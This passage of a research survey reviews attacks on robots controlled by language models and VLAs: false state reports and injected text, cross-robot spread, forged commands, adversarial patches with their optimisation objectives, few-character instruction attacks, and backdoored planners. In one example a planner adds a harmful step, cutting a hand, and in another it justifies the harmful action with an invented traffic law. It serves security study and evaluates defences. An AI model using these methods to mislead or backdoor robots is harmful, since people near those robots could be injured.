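In most settings almost every plan changed, but only about half the attacks reached the final state. The others failed for familiar reasons, such as objects the robot could not reach and actions it could not perform. Both percentages cover only tasks that the robot had completed without an attack, which ranged from 25% to 70% of the total. They also assume that the attacker has already changed the records, so they don't measure how likely that is. The final-state percentages don't measure how often attacks created a hazard either, because an outcome such as fetching a tomato is harmless.

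The researchers also turned the same goals into commands and put them in the same part of the planner's input. In AI2-THOR, a household simulator, commands changed 88% of DeepSeek's plans but only about 6% of Qwen's and 7% of GPT-5.6-luna's. False facts, by contrast, changed all of Qwen's plans and almost half of GPT-5.6-luna's. This is good evidence that a planner can resist injected commands without resisting false facts.

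However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the command. The researchers made sure the false facts suited the field they appeared in and agreed with one another, but did not do this for the commands. Commands also worked much better on GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen in the other two settings, where they changed 29% to 81% of those planners' plans.

When the researchers removed the requirement that records agree with each other in AI2-THOR, the share of DeepSeek plans that adopted the attacker's goal fell from 100% to 37.5%. Comparing the description with an independent source, such as a second camera, might therefore help a defender. The study did not test this or any other defence, but it proposes tracking where each record came from, comparing different sensors, and running checks while the robot carries out its plan.

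Tracking the source of each record would not be enough on its own, because the attack changes only records that the compromised software normally has permission to write. A label naming that software as the source would therefore be accurate. In the soup example, a fresh look inside the microwave would be more useful.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk a set route and return to its starting point. When given a false description of the room, the robot left the route and walked towards a computer. The robot did not send camera images to the planner, so they wrote the descriptions by hand. The trial shows that a false description can change where a real robot goes, but not that an attacker could introduce one when the robot relies on its own perception.

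### Two harmful actions or four

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, compared text placed in a user's task with text placed in a robot's observations. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled one to three robots in a simulated kitchen. The robots could not read signs, so the researchers inserted the text directly into the observations. Their results are therefore an upper limit for the effect of text on a real notice, which a camera might misread.

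One goal required two actions, breaking a mug and an egg. The other required four in order: picking up a knife, opening the microwave, putting the knife inside and closing the door. The results in the table are averages across three styles of text, with five runs for each style in each position.

| Attacker's goal | Actions completed, text in the task | Actions completed, text in the observations |
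|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 57% | 63% |
| Four actions | 45% | 15% |

These percentages count actions rather than completed attacks, so a robot that picks up the knife and opens the microwave scores 50% on the four-action goal without putting anything inside. The longer goal was harder to achieve by injecting text into observations, but the reason is uncertain. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that text in the observations never reaches the module that divides the task into steps. In their later tests with two robots, however, that module read the injected observations and added harmful steps to its list.

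The model partly distinguished the user's task from observations. A bare instruction to break the objects led to 50% of the harmful actions when it was in the task, but only 20% when it was in the observations. More persuasive wording almost erased this difference. The model seems to have had a weak preference for instructions in the task, which an attacker could overcome just by rewording the instruction.

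### Returning to the task

Some robots resumed the user's task after carrying out harmful actions. Every robot that had left its task returned to it when the text looked like a safety notice about the objects, but only 20% did when the text claimed to be an urgent override. A false report that the fridge was out of order usually stopped the robot altogether. The robot put none of the food in the fridge and mostly failed to put it where the attacker wanted.

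If a robot returns to the user's task after an attack, the attack can go unnoticed. In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs in the main comparison, the robot achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's, so a monitor that checked only whether the job was finished would have missed the attack. Returning to the task also doesn't undo the damage. In 19 of the 20 runs where the user wanted a plate, a mug and a bowl put in the fridge, the robot broke the mug before moving it, so it could deliver at most two of the three items.

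### Spread from one robot to another

In experiments with several robots, a single call to the language model chose an action for each robot. The robots, named Alice, Bob and Charlie, were always listed in that order. When only Alice's observations contained the attacker's text, Bob carried out a harmful action in all five runs, but Alice never did when only Bob's observations contained it. With three robots, text in Alice's observations affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, while text in Charlie's observations affected neither Alice nor Bob.

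Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches the text in Bob's observations. That doesn't fit the design they describe, in which the model receives everyone's observations before it writes any action. The model may tend to give this work to robots later in the list. When both Alice and Bob had the text, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4. The paper recommends putting the least trusted robots last, but this advice is based on an unexplained pattern in one small model.

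To limit which text could influence which robot, the researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. With the text in Alice's observations, the number of runs in which Bob did something harmful fell from three of five to none. The share of harmful actions completed by the team fell only from 90% to 50%, because Alice still obeyed the text. If separate calls made no difference, all three runs in which Bob did harm would still land in the shared-call group about one time in twelve. A further test with three robots also found no spread from one robot to another, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

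Separate calls did not completely isolate the robots, which still shared a memory and a list of steps. In three of the five runs, Bob's list included harmful steps, but he ignored them and kept to the user's task. A text written to fit Bob's own job was more effective. It entered the shared memory every time and led him to break the egg in one run of five, after he had finished his work. The paper suggests ending a robot's session as soon as its task is complete, which would have prevented that case.

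### Claims that gain authority from a teammate

A robot may refuse a stranger's order but accept the same content when it arrives as a progress report from another robot. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in simulated teams of three to nine robots. Their tasks included patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital without filming private areas, and handing over secure items.

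The researchers considered two attackers. An outsider can talk to one exposed robot and has to persuade it to pass on a false claim. An insider already controls a robot and can send messages in the team's normal format. Neither can change the models or the software that delivers the messages. The planners were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. All three are older models, but the researchers chose two of them because commercial robots have used them.

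On a test of how well individual robots handled unsafe requests, safety rules in each robot's prompt raised the average score from 66 to 91. The rules protected the team less. In the warehouse patrol with Qwen3 as the planner, an outsider who spoke to one robot still caused an average of 5.6 of six possible zone violations.

How messages are routed can make a large difference. The table shows results for a patrol by six ground robots and three drones, with the safety rules in place and an outside attacker. In one arrangement, a central planner writes an initial plan and the robots then coordinate among themselves. In the other, the robots report only to the central planner, which revises the plan.

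| Model | Unsafe actions when robots message each other | Unsafe actions when robots report to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 of 9 | 1.4 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 of 9 | 1.8 of 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 of 9 | 0.6 of 9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that teams with no central planner are the most vulnerable, but this comparison is weaker because they tested those teams on different tasks. The central planner also offered less protection against an insider when it ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with an average of 4.6 unsafe actions out of eight. With that model, the two arrangements were about equally vulnerable to an outsider on the item-handover task.

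### Checking claims as well as senders

Checking the sender's identity doesn't stop insiders or outsiders, because an insider's messages come from a genuine member of the team and an outsider's arrive through one. Huang and colleagues built a gate that checks the claim in a message instead. If a robot reports that a zone is clear, for example, the gate looks for supporting evidence such as a local inspection. If there is none, the gate delivers the message with a warning that it does not prove the claim.

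In tests on Qwen3 with one task for each of three ways of organising a team, the gate reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6% and the number of different unsafe actions across the runs from 81 to 45. It helped most against outsiders when robots messaged each other. In the warehouse patrol, it reduced the violation rate from 93% to 44%. Against an insider in the patrol with drones, the rate fell only from 67% to 54%.

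More than a third of cases still ended in a violation, perhaps partly because the gate only adds a warning, which the next planner can ignore. A stricter gate could withhold unsupported claims from any decision that needs them, but it might also delay robots whose reports are accurate but can't be verified. The experiments measured the gate's effect on attacks but not on ordinary teamwork, so it is unknown how much even the mild version hinders that teamwork.

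The broader proposal is to attach facts to each claim, including its source, supporting evidence, age and what it authorises. A report that a corridor is clear could then help a robot choose a route without authorising it to enter a restricted zone.

### Commands replaced after the model has decided

Many robots send sensor data to a language model in the cloud and receive commands in return. In the Sydney survey, Huang and colleagues describe work by Shaikh and others on an attacker who intercepts this traffic. The attacker can alter the data on its way to the model, which has much the same effect as a false state report, or alter the command on its way back, which doesn't require misleading the model.

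In the survey's example, the model sends a cleaning robot a safe command to stop, but an attacker replaces it with a command to continue cleaning. The robot keeps cleaning even though the model's safety training worked and a record kept in the cloud would show the correct decision. The survey gives no success rate for the attack. Once an attacker can rewrite commands, success depends on whether the robot accepts the forged command, not on how the model responds to text.

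Attacks of this kind are older than language-model robots. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) reports an experiment on the Raven, a surgical robot controlled over a network. After observing the traffic, the researchers sent their own packets and took control. The robot treated the irregularity in the packet numbers as ordinary data loss.

Authenticating the messages would expose the substitution, if the robot also rejects replayed commands. But in the soup example, the robot would still accept the command to start the microwave, because the real planner issued it after reading a false description of the room.

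## Experiments with altered images and objects

Adversarial patches and objects make the model misread the scene, so unlike misleading signs, they need no words. Most recent experiments with them target VLAs and count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. A robot that fails by dropping a bottle or standing still may cause no harm, and making a robot fail is much easier than making it carry out a task the attacker chose.

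### How a small change alters a movement

Suppose one of a model's outputs, such as how far to move the arm sideways, were a weighted sum of the numbers in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each has a weight of plus or minus 0.0001, changing one number barely affects the output. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one. Changing each by 3% of its range shifts the output by about 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.001. A patch covering 5% of a mid-grey image can shift it by about 0.38, because the attacker can set each number in the patch to its minimum or maximum. Real models are more complicated, but attackers exploit the same accumulation of small effects.

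For a single image x with correct output y, the attacker looks for

δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ

Here f is the model, δ is the change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. L measures how wrong the output is, and "arg max" gives the change that makes L largest.

A robot takes a new image after each movement or short series of movements, so its attacker has to consider the whole task. The following version adapts the notation of Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*:

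âₜ = f(x̂ₜ ⊕ p, l)

ŝₜ₊₁ = T(ŝₜ, âₜ)

p* = arg max L({sₜ}, {ŝₜ}), over all p in P

At step t, the model receives the instruction l and the camera image x̂ₜ, which contains the patch p, and outputs the action âₜ. T describes how the world responds. The robot would reach the states sₜ without the patch, and it reaches the states ŝₜ with it. L now measures how much the two sequences of states differ, and P is the set of patches the attacker could print and place.

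The patch has to keep working as the arm moves and the view changes, because a robot misled by only one image may correct itself after the next. If each movement is 1 centimetre long and the patch changes its direction by 45 degrees, one error leaves the arm about 0.8 centimetres from where it should be, and fifty in a row leave it about 38 centimetres away.

### Making a robot fail

In September 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues tested a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres on π0 and RDT, two VLAs that controlled a pair of simulated arms in 13 tasks (*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The attack is black-box, so they needed only the models' outputs to design the pattern, but the search took about a week on one graphics processor.

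The paper reports that the ball cut average success by 31.2% to 39.9%. The results for individual tasks confirm that these are percentage points. The averages below are calculated from those results and differ from the paper's averages by up to 2.4 points.

| Model and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Fall in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, clear table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
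| RDT, clear table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| π0, clutter and varied lighting | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |
| RDT, clutter and varied lighting | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |

The drops in points are similar, but on cluttered tables the robots lost almost all their success. The ball still lowered their success by 14 to 19 points when only one of the three cameras could see it.

Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball, so part of the effect may come simply from adding an unfamiliar object. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran a similar control for their attack, DURA. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of simulated tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place. With DURA's patches, which look like natural pictures, it failed 100% of the time when the attacker knew the whole model and 86% when the attacker saw only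 its predicted actions. The patch's pattern matters, but researchers who omit this control could overestimate its effect.

An attacker may not be able to query the robot's own model. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) designed a patch using one openly published model and tried it on others. A VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The patch exploits this by making the real arm harder for the model to recognise and by imitating the arm, so the robot plans from the wrong starting point.

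The researchers made their main patch on a version of OpenVLA and tested it on 11 other models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Without a patch, these models failed 13% of the time on average. Random noise raised this to 15%, a plain picture of a robot arm to 20%, the best older patch to 38% and VLA-Hijack to 62%. The last average hides large differences between model families:

| Models under attack | Failure without a patch | Failure with VLA-Hijack |
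|---|---|---|
| Three other versions of OpenVLA | 29% | 100% |
| Four versions of UniVLA | 5% | 74% |
| Four versions of CronusVLA | 8% | 21% |

CronusVLA may be resistant because it uses several successive images instead of one, but the experiment didn't test that feature separately. The near-total failure of the OpenVLA versions is less surprising because they share an origin. Li and colleagues note in their survey of VLA safety that developers training a model for a robot usually change its image-processing part only slightly or not at all. A weakness in a public model can therefore persist in robots built on it.

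Wang, Han and colleagues tested a grey-box attack in which the attacker observes only the first frames of a task. With a patch made from 30 frames of tasks that could last 220 to 520 steps, OpenVLA failed 81% of the time on average. With 10 frames, it failed 59% of the time. These rates include failures that would have happened without the patch. They may also have been counted differently from Fu and colleagues' rates, because one rival patch has a failure rate of only 12% on long tasks. Fu and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 45% of the time on long tasks with no patch.

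### Making it do something else

DURA is designed to make a robot perform one fixed movement, such as standing still or moving forward. Its "attack success rate" counts any failed task, but Han, Yao and colleagues separately measured how often OpenVLA made the chosen movement. It did so in 25% of steps with no patch, rising to 67% when the attacker saw only predicted actions and 82% when the attacker had full access. The patches therefore gave substantial control over the arm, though not over a whole task. The limited-access version used about 200,000 queries per patch by default, which is feasible on a copy of the model but hardly feasible on someone else's robot.

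To redirect a robot to another task, the attacker needs a different objective. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, define it as

δ* = arg max Σₑ G(ξₑ(δ, c)), over all δ in Δ

where c is the user's instruction and ξₑ is the path the robot follows from starting layout e. G is 1 if that path completes the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. A robot that just fails adds nothing to the sum.

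Earlier attacks recorded the robot doing the attacker's task, then looked for an image change that reproduced the recorded movements. But the change moves the arm to positions that aren't in the recording, where the recorded movements no longer fit. TRACO, a method by Ye and colleagues, runs the robot with the current image change and revises it for the positions the arm actually reaches. In one scene, three image changes produced with the earlier approach matched the recorded movements more closely than TRACO's did, but all three failed and TRACO's succeeded. How closely an attack matches the recorded movements is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work.

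The attacker needs full access to the model and must design a separate alteration for each pair of tasks. In room layouts not used for the design, TRACO's slight change to the whole image redirected five VLAs 76% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the older method and 0% for random noise. Changing the whole image would normally require access to the robot's camera feed, so the results for patches are more relevant to an attacker who can only leave an object in the room. With patches, TRACO succeeded 51% of the time and the older method 46%, and TRACO did worse on two of the five models. The attackers' tasks were harmless, such as picking up an orange instead of an apple, so these rates don't measure how often an attack would cause dangerous behavior.

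### Small changes to the instruction

Wording can have similar effects on a VLA. Jones, Robey and colleagues added computed text to OpenVLA's instructions in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025). Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues explain in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that the added text produced chosen low-level movements and sustained them over many steps as the camera image changed. Inducing a whole task is harder because the robot has to reach, grasp, carry and release in the right order.

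In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues made robots carry out an attacker's task by changing a few characters of the user's request. The altered request still had to read as the original and could not name the attacker's goal. An attack counted only if the robot ended in the state the attacker wanted and left the user's task undone. Across nine vision-language-action models (VLAs), the attacks succeeded 83% to 97.5% of the time, with a median of two to five changed characters. In π0.5, the effect came mainly from the word for the destination. When the researchers restored the model's internal signals for that word, the robot's first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task.

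These rates cover only scenes in which the robot could complete both tasks when asked plainly. Across all scenes, the rate would be at most 64% for OpenVLA and 89% for π0.5. The attacker could also try many wordings in an exact copy of the scene and keep one that worked. The experiment therefore shows that a damaging misspelling exists for most scenes, but it does not show that a random typing error is likely to be damaging.

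A model's average performance under ordinary changes does little to predict its adversarial failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested VLAs under seven kinds of non-adversarial change. Changes to the wording of instructions had the second-smallest effect, apparently because the models relied less on the instruction than expected, but they still lowered success by an average of 25 points.

Correcting the text before it reaches the model makes attacks less successful. On π0.5, a spelling corrector cut attack success from 95% to 32% and kept 97% of the robot's ordinary success. Replacing each request with the nearest entry on a list of known tasks cut attack success to 7% and kept 94% of ordinary success. However, a robot limited to listed tasks loses much of the flexibility a language model is meant to provide.

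### Whether a written plan would help

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that works without a planner has no written steps for an attacker to forge or delete, but an attacker can still add patches to its camera images or alter its instructions.

A planner above the VLA might not reveal the attack either. In a physical test of TRACO, the user asked for a toy bee and the arm picked up a watch. If a planner had written the step "pick up the bee", that step would still have looked correct.

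Reasoning written by the VLA itself might be more revealing. Ye and colleagues also attacked InstructVLA, which reasons in words before it moves. In new layouts, an existing attack on its movements alone redirected it in about 10% of runs, as did an attack on its reasoning alone. TRAP, which attacks both at once, succeeded in 44%, and TRACO raised that to 54%. The attacks succeeded often only when they also pushed the written reasoning towards the wrong task, so a monitor could compare that reasoning with the user's request. No one is known to have tested such a monitor against this attack. Rewording the user's request cut TRACO's success rate from 54% to 17%.

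Removing the written plan therefore seems to close a few entry points but leave the main weakness, and it removes a place where someone might notice the attack. The evidence is indirect, because no known study has attacked the same robot with and without a plan under otherwise equal conditions. Patches designed for InstructVLA redirected a version without written reasoning in at most 12% of runs, but that version also used joint readings, and the researchers did not redesign the patches for it.

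### Training on patched images

Engineers can train a VLA on patched images until it moves correctly despite the patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a patch attack called EDPA and a training method that adjusts only the image-processing part of the model. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the method against an attacker who redesigns the patch after the training. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, with patches in both camera views.

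| Tasks and model | No patch | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal tasks, before training | 97.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Goal tasks, after training | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long tasks, before training | 93.2% | 10.0% | – |
| Long tasks, after training | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The training lowered ordinary success by less than one point here and by two points on the original OpenVLA. It appears to protect almost completely against the original patch, but the robot still failed more than half of long tasks under the redesigned patch. The training also did little against a different attack, AGSD. The trained OpenVLA completed 60% of goal tasks under EDPA but only 3% under AGSD. With another training method, SARF, the figures were 75% and 73%, with no meaningful loss of ordinary success, so broader protection is possible.

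Robustness to altered images may not extend to other inputs. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that models trained to resist visual changes gained no protection against other types.

Zhang and colleagues also found that protection learned on one set of tasks can be copied to a model for another. For each trained model i, they calculated the change in its image-processing weights:

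Δᵢ = θᵢ(after training) − θᵢ(before training)

They then averaged the changes from two sets of tasks and added the result to a model for a third. The two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their average had a length of 7.8, compared with a mean of 10.6 for the originals. Scaling the average back up to 10.6 raised success under the original patch from 77% to 95% on goal tasks and from 62% to 79% on long ones. Redesigned patches reduced these figures to 81% and 47%. The method could save developers from repeating the training for every new task, but it works only between models with the same image-processing design and starting weights.

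Simple image filters require fewer resources but barely work. Against Wang, Han and colleagues' patch, compressing or blurring the image reduced the average failure rate from 81% to about 80%. DURA still made OpenVLA fail 90% of the time under the strongest compression tested.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

A patch can make a model look for its arm in the wrong place, but it can't change the readings from the arm's joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this difference to detect attacks. Their check calculates where the arm should appear in the image and compares that with where the model's visual features suggest it is:

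D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²)

Here πₖ is the share of arm-like features in region k of the image, and dₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should appear. If every arm-like feature is on the arm, D is zero. If half are on the arm and half are on a patch 20 units away, D is about 14. When D exceeds a threshold, the system hides the regions that contribute most to D.

The researchers report that the defence raised task success under attack in simulation and also worked on a real arm. Two attacks designed to evade the check disrupted the robot less than the original attacks did. The defence needs no retraining, but it needs a calibrated camera and joint readings that the attacker can't falsify. Another drawback is that each false alarm would hide part of a genuine image.

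The check tests for confusion about the robot, so it might miss a patch that causes confusion only about an object. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies such patches, which let an attacker choose which object the robot mishandles.

### What survives on real robots

Researchers have tried most of these designs on physical arms.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Carrier | Goal | Result on a real robot |
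|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned ball | Model outputs | Object on the table | Failure | Success fell from 60% to 28% (π0) and from 43% to 18% (RDT) |
| Patch from the first frames | Some internal information and the start of a task | Printed patch | Failure | Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another |
| VLA-Hijack | A similar public model | Digital patch | Failure | Simulation only |
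| DURA | Whole model, or its predicted actions | Natural-looking printed patch | One fixed movement | Arm stopped when the patch appeared and resumed when it was removed |
| TRACO | Whole model | Printed patch on a wall | Another task | Attacker's task completed in 8 of 15 trials |
| Altered instruction | Repeated runs of the model | A few characters | Another task | Robots mostly failed the original task |

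The strongest evidence is that altered images and objects can make robots fail. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 50 trials per task with and without the patch, and success rates fell by far too much for chance to explain. When Yang and colleagues used a printed version of the ball, it had about four fifths of the effect of the simulated one. Patches also worked on the arm that Zhang and colleagues used to test their copied protection. The protection raised average success under attack from 20% to 46%, but the robot still failed more than half the time.

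The results for physical redirection are less certain. TRACO completed the attacker's task in 8 of 15 trials, and the older method did so in 4 of 15. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. TRACO's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

The physical tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. Wang, Han and colleagues kept their patch roughly facing the camera, and Ye and colleagues put theirs at one fixed spot on a wall. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* were most fragile to changes in camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. A new camera angle alone might therefore make a robot fail, so tests of a patch from different angles also need trials without the patch at each angle.

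*Beyond the Patch* (2026) tested patterned three-dimensional objects under a wider range of conditions. The objects misled real robots in dim, bright and changing light, and when the objects were moving or partly covered. The robots used visuomotor policies, which turn images into movements, so the results may not carry over fully to VLAs. No known test on a VLA-controlled robot has measured how a patch's effect changes with its distance from the camera.

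## Experiments with planners corrupted before use

An attacker who sends false reports has to reach the robot while it is working, whereas one who plants a backdoor corrupts the planner beforehand and then needs only the trigger to appear.

### How one planner learns two behaviours

The attacker trains the planner on two kinds of example. Ordinary requests come with correct plans, and requests that contain the trigger come with the attacker's plan. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Troj*, express this as minimising the sum of two average errors:

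E[L(F(x), y)] + E[L(F(x ⊕ t), y*)]

F is the planner, x is an ordinary request and y is its correct plan. When the trigger t is added to the request, y* is the plan the attacker wants. L is again the error in the output. An honest developer would minimise only the first term. The second term adds an exception for requests containing the trigger, and the planner loses little ordinary skill as long as it can distinguish these from ordinary requests.

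An attacker chooses separately where to plant the fault and what triggers it. The fault can be in the training data and hence the model's weights, in a component added to the model, in the worked examples in its prompt, or in a document it looks up. The trigger can be a word, an object or a whole situation. The fault's location determines who could have planted the backdoor and what the owner must replace to remove it. The trigger determines who can activate it, since someone has to say a made-up word but an object only has to be in view.

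*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows that a few poisoned examples in the prompt lead a language model to write robot programs with a hidden defect, without any change to its weights. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) notes that the attack uses both text and visual cues. The attack worked in simulation and on real systems, and checks on the robot's side helped only partly. Another early attack, *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), made a robot swap the objects in its instruction, so that when told to "put rubbish in bin" it tried to put the bin in the rubbish.

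### BALD's three routes

In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks, together called BALD, on planners for cars and household robots. They used GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-7B and PaLM2, all now obsolete. In each attack, the attacker fine-tunes a planner (trains it further for a particular job) and publishes it for others to download.

The first route uses a rare phrase as the trigger. The attacker must get that phrase into the planner's prompt, which Jiao and colleagues assume requires breaking into the system while it runs. The second uses a situation as the trigger, such as a grey trash bin in the road, which an attacker can set up without accessing any software.

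The third attack works on planners that look up similar past cases before they decide. The attacker adds records to the database that are factually correct but contain the trigger phrase. When the car encounters a matching scene, the planner retrieves one of these records, and the phrase activates the backdoor. Because the record is accurate and the request is ordinary, neither looks suspicious on its own.

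The table shows how often the planner made the attacker's chosen decision, first in a highway simulator, where that decision was a wrong lane change, and then on descriptions of street scenes, where it was to drive at an obstacle.

| Model | Word | Situation | Retrieved record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 95% / 78% | 100% / 36% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100% / 100% | 74% / 86% | 97% / 36% |
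| PaLM2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 36% | 95% / 36% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates of over 65% and up to 90% for triggers based on situations, but the detailed results range from 36% to 100%, with an average of 78%. Both extremes come from PaLM2. In the highway scenes, the trigger always worked, but the attack also misfired in 42% of scenes that only resembled the trigger. In the street scenes, the trigger worked 36% of the time and the attack misfired in 2% of similar scenes. Situations are not clearly bounded, so an attacker who wants a reliable trigger may have to accept one that also goes off by accident.

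The low success rates for attacks through retrieved records come from failures in retrieval, not from the model. The street-scene records described a trash bin in general terms, and the system retrieved one only 36% of the time, but the planner followed the record whenever it was retrieved. The highway records described one particular car with its hazard lights on, and the attack almost always worked.

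In the household tests, an attack succeeded only if the robot put a knife on the bed in the simulator. Attacks on the GPT planner succeeded every time with the word and retrieval routes, and 85% of the time when the trigger was any task in the kitchen, though there were at most 19 test tasks. In one plan, the robot puts a plate in the sink as asked, then fetches a knife and puts it on the bed. Anyone who compared that plan with the request would see the extra steps. The planner's stated reasons are less helpful to an overseer. In a driving example, they include an invented traffic law and a claim that accelerating past the bin is safe.

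### Five ordinary steps and a harmful one

Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University called their attack Robo-Troj when they released their paper in April 2025, but they call it MuTRAP in the current version.

In the attacked design, robots send requests to a language model on a central server. A developer adapts the model to a kitchen or a hospital without changing its weights, by training a soft prompt, a small block of numbers that goes in front of every request. The attacker poisons this block by supplying the training data or controlling the training, and is assumed to have full access to the model at that stage. After delivery, the attacker can't change the planner or the robot's hardware, and someone must include the trigger word in a request to activate the attack.

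In the hardware demonstration, the request was to serve an apple and ended with a made-up word. The planner instructed the robot to find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it and cut a hand. The first five steps could belong to a harmless plan. The last is harmful in any setting, so even a filter that checks one step at a time could block it. Such a filter could not do the same in the example with the metal spoon and the microwave.

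Across seven open models with up to about eight billion parameters, triggered plans contained 97% to 100% of the attacker's steps. The score gives equal credit for finding the knife, grabbing it and cutting the hand, so a plan could score two thirds without including the injury. But even the lowest score, 97.3%, means that at least 92% of plans contained all three steps.

These are planning results. The success rates Al Nahian and colleagues report from VirtualHome are for ordinary requests. Five backdoored planners completed between 45% and 71% of these on average, each slightly more than the same model without a backdoor. The harmful plans are shown only in demonstrations. The website *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* has one in simulation and one on a real robot, a UR5e arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. The paper does not report how often harmful plans succeed physically.

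A CTV News article by Van Wonderen (2026), *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, says the team "hacked an LLM", but in the paper the language model stays unchanged and only the soft prompt is corrupt. The researchers also tested no proprietary models, though the article mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The article is right about the practical worry that robot makers often rely on AI components trained by others. The same university has since built PROTEA, which checks finished plans for hidden harm.

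### Backdoors that survive further training

People who download a VLA often fine-tune it on their own robot and tasks, which might overwrite a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how much protection this fine-tuning gives. The attacker corrupts the model before release but cannot influence the user's fine-tuning, which uses no poisoned examples.

An older backdoor called BadVLA mostly failed this test, with an attack success rate of 31.7% on OpenVLA after the user fine-tuned the model. The new attack, INFUSE, reached 95.3% because it puts the backdoor only in the parts that process images and language, which fine-tuning changes far less than the parts that produce movements. The rate fell to 42% when Zhou and colleagues spread the backdoor over the whole model, and to 11% when they put it in the parts that change most.

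An attack counts as successful here if the robot fails its task when a trigger object, such as a blue mug, is in view. In simulation, OpenVLA backdoored with INFUSE completed 95% of tasks without the trigger and 3% with it. On a real arm, the reported attack success rate was 79.8%. The robot completed 28% of tasks without the trigger and 5% with it, while an uncorrupted model completed 29%. The backdoor clearly still worked on hardware, but the robot would have failed most of those tasks without the trigger too.

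In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested a more demanding backdoor, meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when a trigger object appears, pick up that object and place it on a plate. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack worked 78% of the time on average across four VLAs in simulation. In one setting, 5,000 steps of further training on clean data cut the attack's success rate only from 86% to 73%, and success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95% to 90%.

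On a real arm, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the user's task in 72. The training data for each task contained two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones. With the same share of poisoned data, two older attacks had average success rates of at most 15.5% in simulation. The attacker in this study also designs the trigger using the model's weights and runs the training, so the results don't show that slipping two bad recordings into a shared dataset is enough to take over a robot.

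### Why passing ordinary tests proves little

A backdoored planner can score slightly better than a clean one on ordinary tasks. On the street scenes, GPT-3.5 with BALD's word trigger made the right decision 74% of the time when the trigger was absent, compared with 72% for a version fine-tuned without the backdoor. If 1% of available planners are corrupt, and an acceptance test passes 95% of those and 96% of clean ones, passing the test lowers a planner's chance of being corrupt only from 1% to 0.99%.

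Situation triggers can make a backdoor easier to detect by lowering accuracy on ordinary decisions. In highway driving, GPT-3.5 with such a backdoor made 78% of ordinary decisions correctly, compared with 100% for the version fine-tuned without the backdoor. But a buyer may have no clean version for comparison, and the original model scored only 69% without fine-tuning, so the backdoored planner would look like an improvement.

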